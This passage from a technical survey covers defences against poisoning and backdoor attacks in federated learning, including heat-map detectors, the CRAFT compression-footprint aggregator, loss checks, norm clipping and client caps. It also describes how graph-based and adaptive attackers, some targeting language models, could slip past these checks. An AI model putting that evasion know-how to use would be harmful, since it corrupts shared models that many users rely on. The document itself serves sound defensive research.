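Steps 4 and 5 are meant to keep honest clients that a simple outlier test would reject because their data is unusual. The number of malicious clients may change from round to round, because each attacker chooses each time whether to behave honestly.

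The projection helps against attackers whose updates vary strongly, but a quiet attacker can hide in the directions it leaves out. Zhang, Yang and colleagues prove a limit on how far apart two updates can be in all directions together. If a malicious update is within $\gamma\varepsilon$ of a benign one after projection, the full distance $D$ between them obeys

$$D^2 - (\gamma\varepsilon)^2 \;\le\; 2\lambda_2\,(d-2)(n-1)$$

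up to rounding of $\gamma$. Here $n$ is the number of clients, $d$ the number of parameters and $\lambda_2$ the variance along the second direction. For 25 clients and the 1.66 million parameters of McMahan and colleagues' network, the right side is about 80 million times $\lambda_2$, so the bound is almost useless. It can be much tighter, because 25 updates can vary in at most 24 directions. Replacing $d-2$ with $n-3$ reduces the right side to 1,056 times $\lambda_2$, but this still allows a distance of more than 32 standard deviations.

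### Testing what a model does

A server can also run each uploaded model and examine its behaviour. In GCAMA, a method that Zheng, Li and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Detecting Poisoning Attacks on Federated Learning Using Gradient-Weighted Class Activation Mapping*, the server turns every upload into a heat map. For an image classifier, such a map shows which parts of an image led the network to its answer. The technique takes the feature maps $A^k$ from one of the network's layers and calculates

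$$M=\max\Big\{0,\sum_k a_k A^k\Big\}$$

where $a_k$ is the average effect of feature map $k$ on the score of the chosen class. An autoencoder then checks the heat maps. If it has learned to rebuild maps from honest models, it should do badly on unusual ones, and a large error marks the upload as suspicious.

A later version, LayerCAM-AE, uses a more detailed heat map. Zheng, Yuan and colleagues described it in *A Novel Defense Against Poisoning Attacks on Federated Learning* (2024). In their 2025 paper, they report that it found every malicious upload and raised no false alarms on SVHN, a set of house-number photographs, and CIFAR-100, with both IID and non-IID data. These perfect scores are less impressive if the attacks change the model's behaviour strongly, because that would make them easier to detect. The two rival detectors, ResNet-50 and RegNetY-800MF, are also general-purpose image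 networks rather than established poisoning defences such as Krum.

These results don't carry over directly to the published graph attacks. Li and colleagues attacked support vector machines, which have no feature maps, and Cai and colleagues attacked language models. A defender would need another way to describe how such models behave.

Representational similarity works on more kinds of network. The server gives every model the same inputs and records the activity of a hidden layer, $h(x)$. It then calculates how differently the model represents each pair of inputs, for example as

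$$R_{ab}=1-\rho\big(h(x_a),h(x_b)\big)$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation. The server can compare the resulting tables across clients, even if similar models arrange their internal units in a different order. *Runtime Backdoor Detection for Federated Learning via Representational Dissimilarity Analysis* (2025) applies this kind of analysis to backdoors. An untargeted attack changes behaviour more widely, which may make it easier to detect, but a test on backdoors can't confirm this.

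The simplest behavioural check is the loss on held-out data, which an earlier defence called Zeno uses. For convex losses, such as those of the support vector machines in the graph-attack experiments, this check also limits the harm. If the server accepts a malicious model $w^a$ only when its loss exceeds that of the benign average by at most $\delta$, then

$$F(w^g)\le(1-\alpha)F(\bar w)+\alpha F(w^a)\le F(\bar w)+\alpha\delta$$

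With a weight $\alpha$ of 0.2 and a tolerance of 0.1, the attacker can raise the global loss by at most 0.02 in a round, however it combines the overheard models. The server needs data that represents all clients. If the clients' data is non-IID, the server also needs a large tolerance, because an honest client's local model may do badly on the other clients' data. The guarantee requires a convex loss, so it doesn't apply to neural networks.

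### Compression footprints

CRAFT, the defence by Shome and Eiers, uses lossy compression, which many systems already need to save bandwidth. How compression changes an update depends on patterns in its values that distance tests ignore. The server decompresses the uploads and puts all parameters on a common scale. It then compresses and decompresses each update itself, so that clients can't falsify the results, and records five measures: the relative error, the change in direction, the mean squared error, the change in the share of near-zero values, and the reduction in size.

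These five numbers are the update's footprint. The server finds the smallest ball that is centred on one client's footprint and contains more than half of the clients. A client at distance $d$ from the centre, measured in units of the ball's radius, receives the trust weight

$$a=\frac{1}{1+(2d)^4}$$

The server then takes a weighted median of the original updates. A client's trust weight is 0.5 halfway to the edge of the ball and 0.06 at the edge. In the main experiments, 16 of 25 clients were honest and the ball contained 13, so in every round at least three honest clients were outside it and CRAFT ignored them almost completely. With IID data and no attack, accuracy still stayed close to that of plain averaging.

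Shome and Eiers tested seven aggregation rules against six attacks on three datasets. CRAFT had the highest accuracy in 7 of the 18 cases and was within 1.7 percentage points of the best in the others. It gives each client a weight instead of classifying it as malicious or honest, so it has no detection or false-alarm rate. The closest equivalent is the total weight of the malicious clients, which under the reversed-average attack on CIFAR-10 was 0.03% when 32% of clients were malicious and 0.62% when 40% were. CRAFT also increased the server's time per round on CIFAR-10 from 0.40 to 1.35 seconds.

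In another test, the attacker could adapt by scaling the reversed average up or down, running each version through the whole defence and sending the one that did the most damage. This requires knowing the defence's rule and having a good idea of the other clients' updates, so the attacker comes close to an eavesdropper who sees everything. Adapting hardly helped on CIFAR-10 and Purchase. On Fashion-MNIST, it lowered accuracy further and the attackers' weight occasionally jumped, though never to the 36% they would have under plain averaging. However, the attacker could change only the strength of its update, while an eavesdropper could also search for a direction whose footprint resembles an honest client's.

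### Results for graph attacks

Only one of these defences, ViCAM-DFL (Zheng, Gao and colleagues, 2025), specifically targets graph attacks. It is designed to protect decentralised learning from poisoning based on graph neural networks. Like GCAMA, it turns local updates into heat maps that should reveal manipulation. Kai Li and Wei Ni co-wrote both the ViCAM-DFL paper and the main graph attack papers, so they know the attacks well, but a test by another group would be more convincing.

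One can only infer how the other defences would perform. FoolsGold, FLTrust and FLDetector are older than the 2023 graph attack, so their original experiments couldn't include it. Sameera and colleagues tested GShield only against flipped labels. EnCAgg's threat model excludes eavesdropping, because attackers get benign gradients only by training on their own data. It also excludes deliberate adaptation, because attackers don't know the server's rule.

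CRAFT has the most relevant evidence, because four of its six attacks start from statistics of the benign updates. The two graph attacks might still fare differently. A client-graph upload is a weighted sum of honest updates, so its values may compress much as theirs do. The parameter-graph attack mixes values from different positions in the model, which could leave a visible trace because the compressor predicts values from their neighbours.

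### Limiting what one client can do

Some protections don't require the server to recognise an attack. The simplest is a cap on the data size that a client can claim. In the first section's example, four benign clients with 100 examples each returned an average of 1.20, and a malicious client returned 0.20 while claiming 400 examples. A cap changes the result as follows:

| Server's rule | Attacker's weight | New global value | Largest possible shift under distance limit $d_T$ |
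|---|---|---|---|
| No cap | 0.50 | 0.70 | $1.00\,d_T$ |
| Cap of 150 examples | 0.27 | 0.93 | $0.38\,d_T$ |
| Cap of 100 examples | 0.20 | 1.00 | $0.25\,d_T$ |

The last column applies to any malicious model, including one from a graph attack, because the bound depends only on weight and distance. EnCAgg goes further by ignoring data sizes. Either rule also reduces the influence of an honest client that really has 400 examples.

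A cap gives the attacker a reason to use several clients. Four malicious clients that claim 100 examples each would again have half the total weight. The server therefore also needs authenticated enrolment, which ties each client to one verified device or organisation. This stops attacks that rely on large numbers of fake clients. It doesn't stop Li and colleagues' eavesdropper, which is a registered client, but it forces the attacker to take over another real device for every extra upload. The operator can also permanently exclude a client once it is caught.

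Norm clipping limits the length of an update. If a client's update $u$ is longer than a limit $C$, the server shrinks it:

$$u \leftarrow u\cdot\min\Big\{1,\frac{C}{\|u\|}\Big\}$$

If the server clips each client's update to a maximum length $C$, a client with weight $\alpha$ can't contribute more than $\alpha C$ to the change in the global model. This strongly restricts the graph attacks that manipulate whole models. In the three-client example with a global model of (10, 10, 10), a reversed sign made the attacker send (−12.30, −14.61, −9.88), which is 38.7 away from the last global model. With a quarter of the total weight, the attacker would contribute a shift of 9.7. The honest updates have lengths between 3 and 4.6, so a limit of 5 would leave them unchanged and reduce the attacker's contribution to 1.25. Clipping does nothing against a rotated honest update, because rotation doesn't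 make the update longer.

Selecting clients at random makes it harder for an eavesdropper to attack continuously. If the server picks 10 of 100 clients each round, a single attacker takes part in only one round in ten on average, and benign clients can repair some of the damage in between. The attacker also needs the server to pick a client within eavesdropping range in the same round. But its average influence is the same as if all 100 clients took part every round, because a weight of 0.1 in a tenth of the rounds averages 0.01.

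With several attackers, random selection can help the attack. If 20 of the 100 clients are malicious, they make up at least half of the ten selected clients in about 2.5% of rounds. Over 100 rounds, the chance that this happens at least once is 92%. CRAFT and many other robust rules rely on most of the selected clients being honest, so a server using them should select enough clients each round to make a malicious majority very unlikely.
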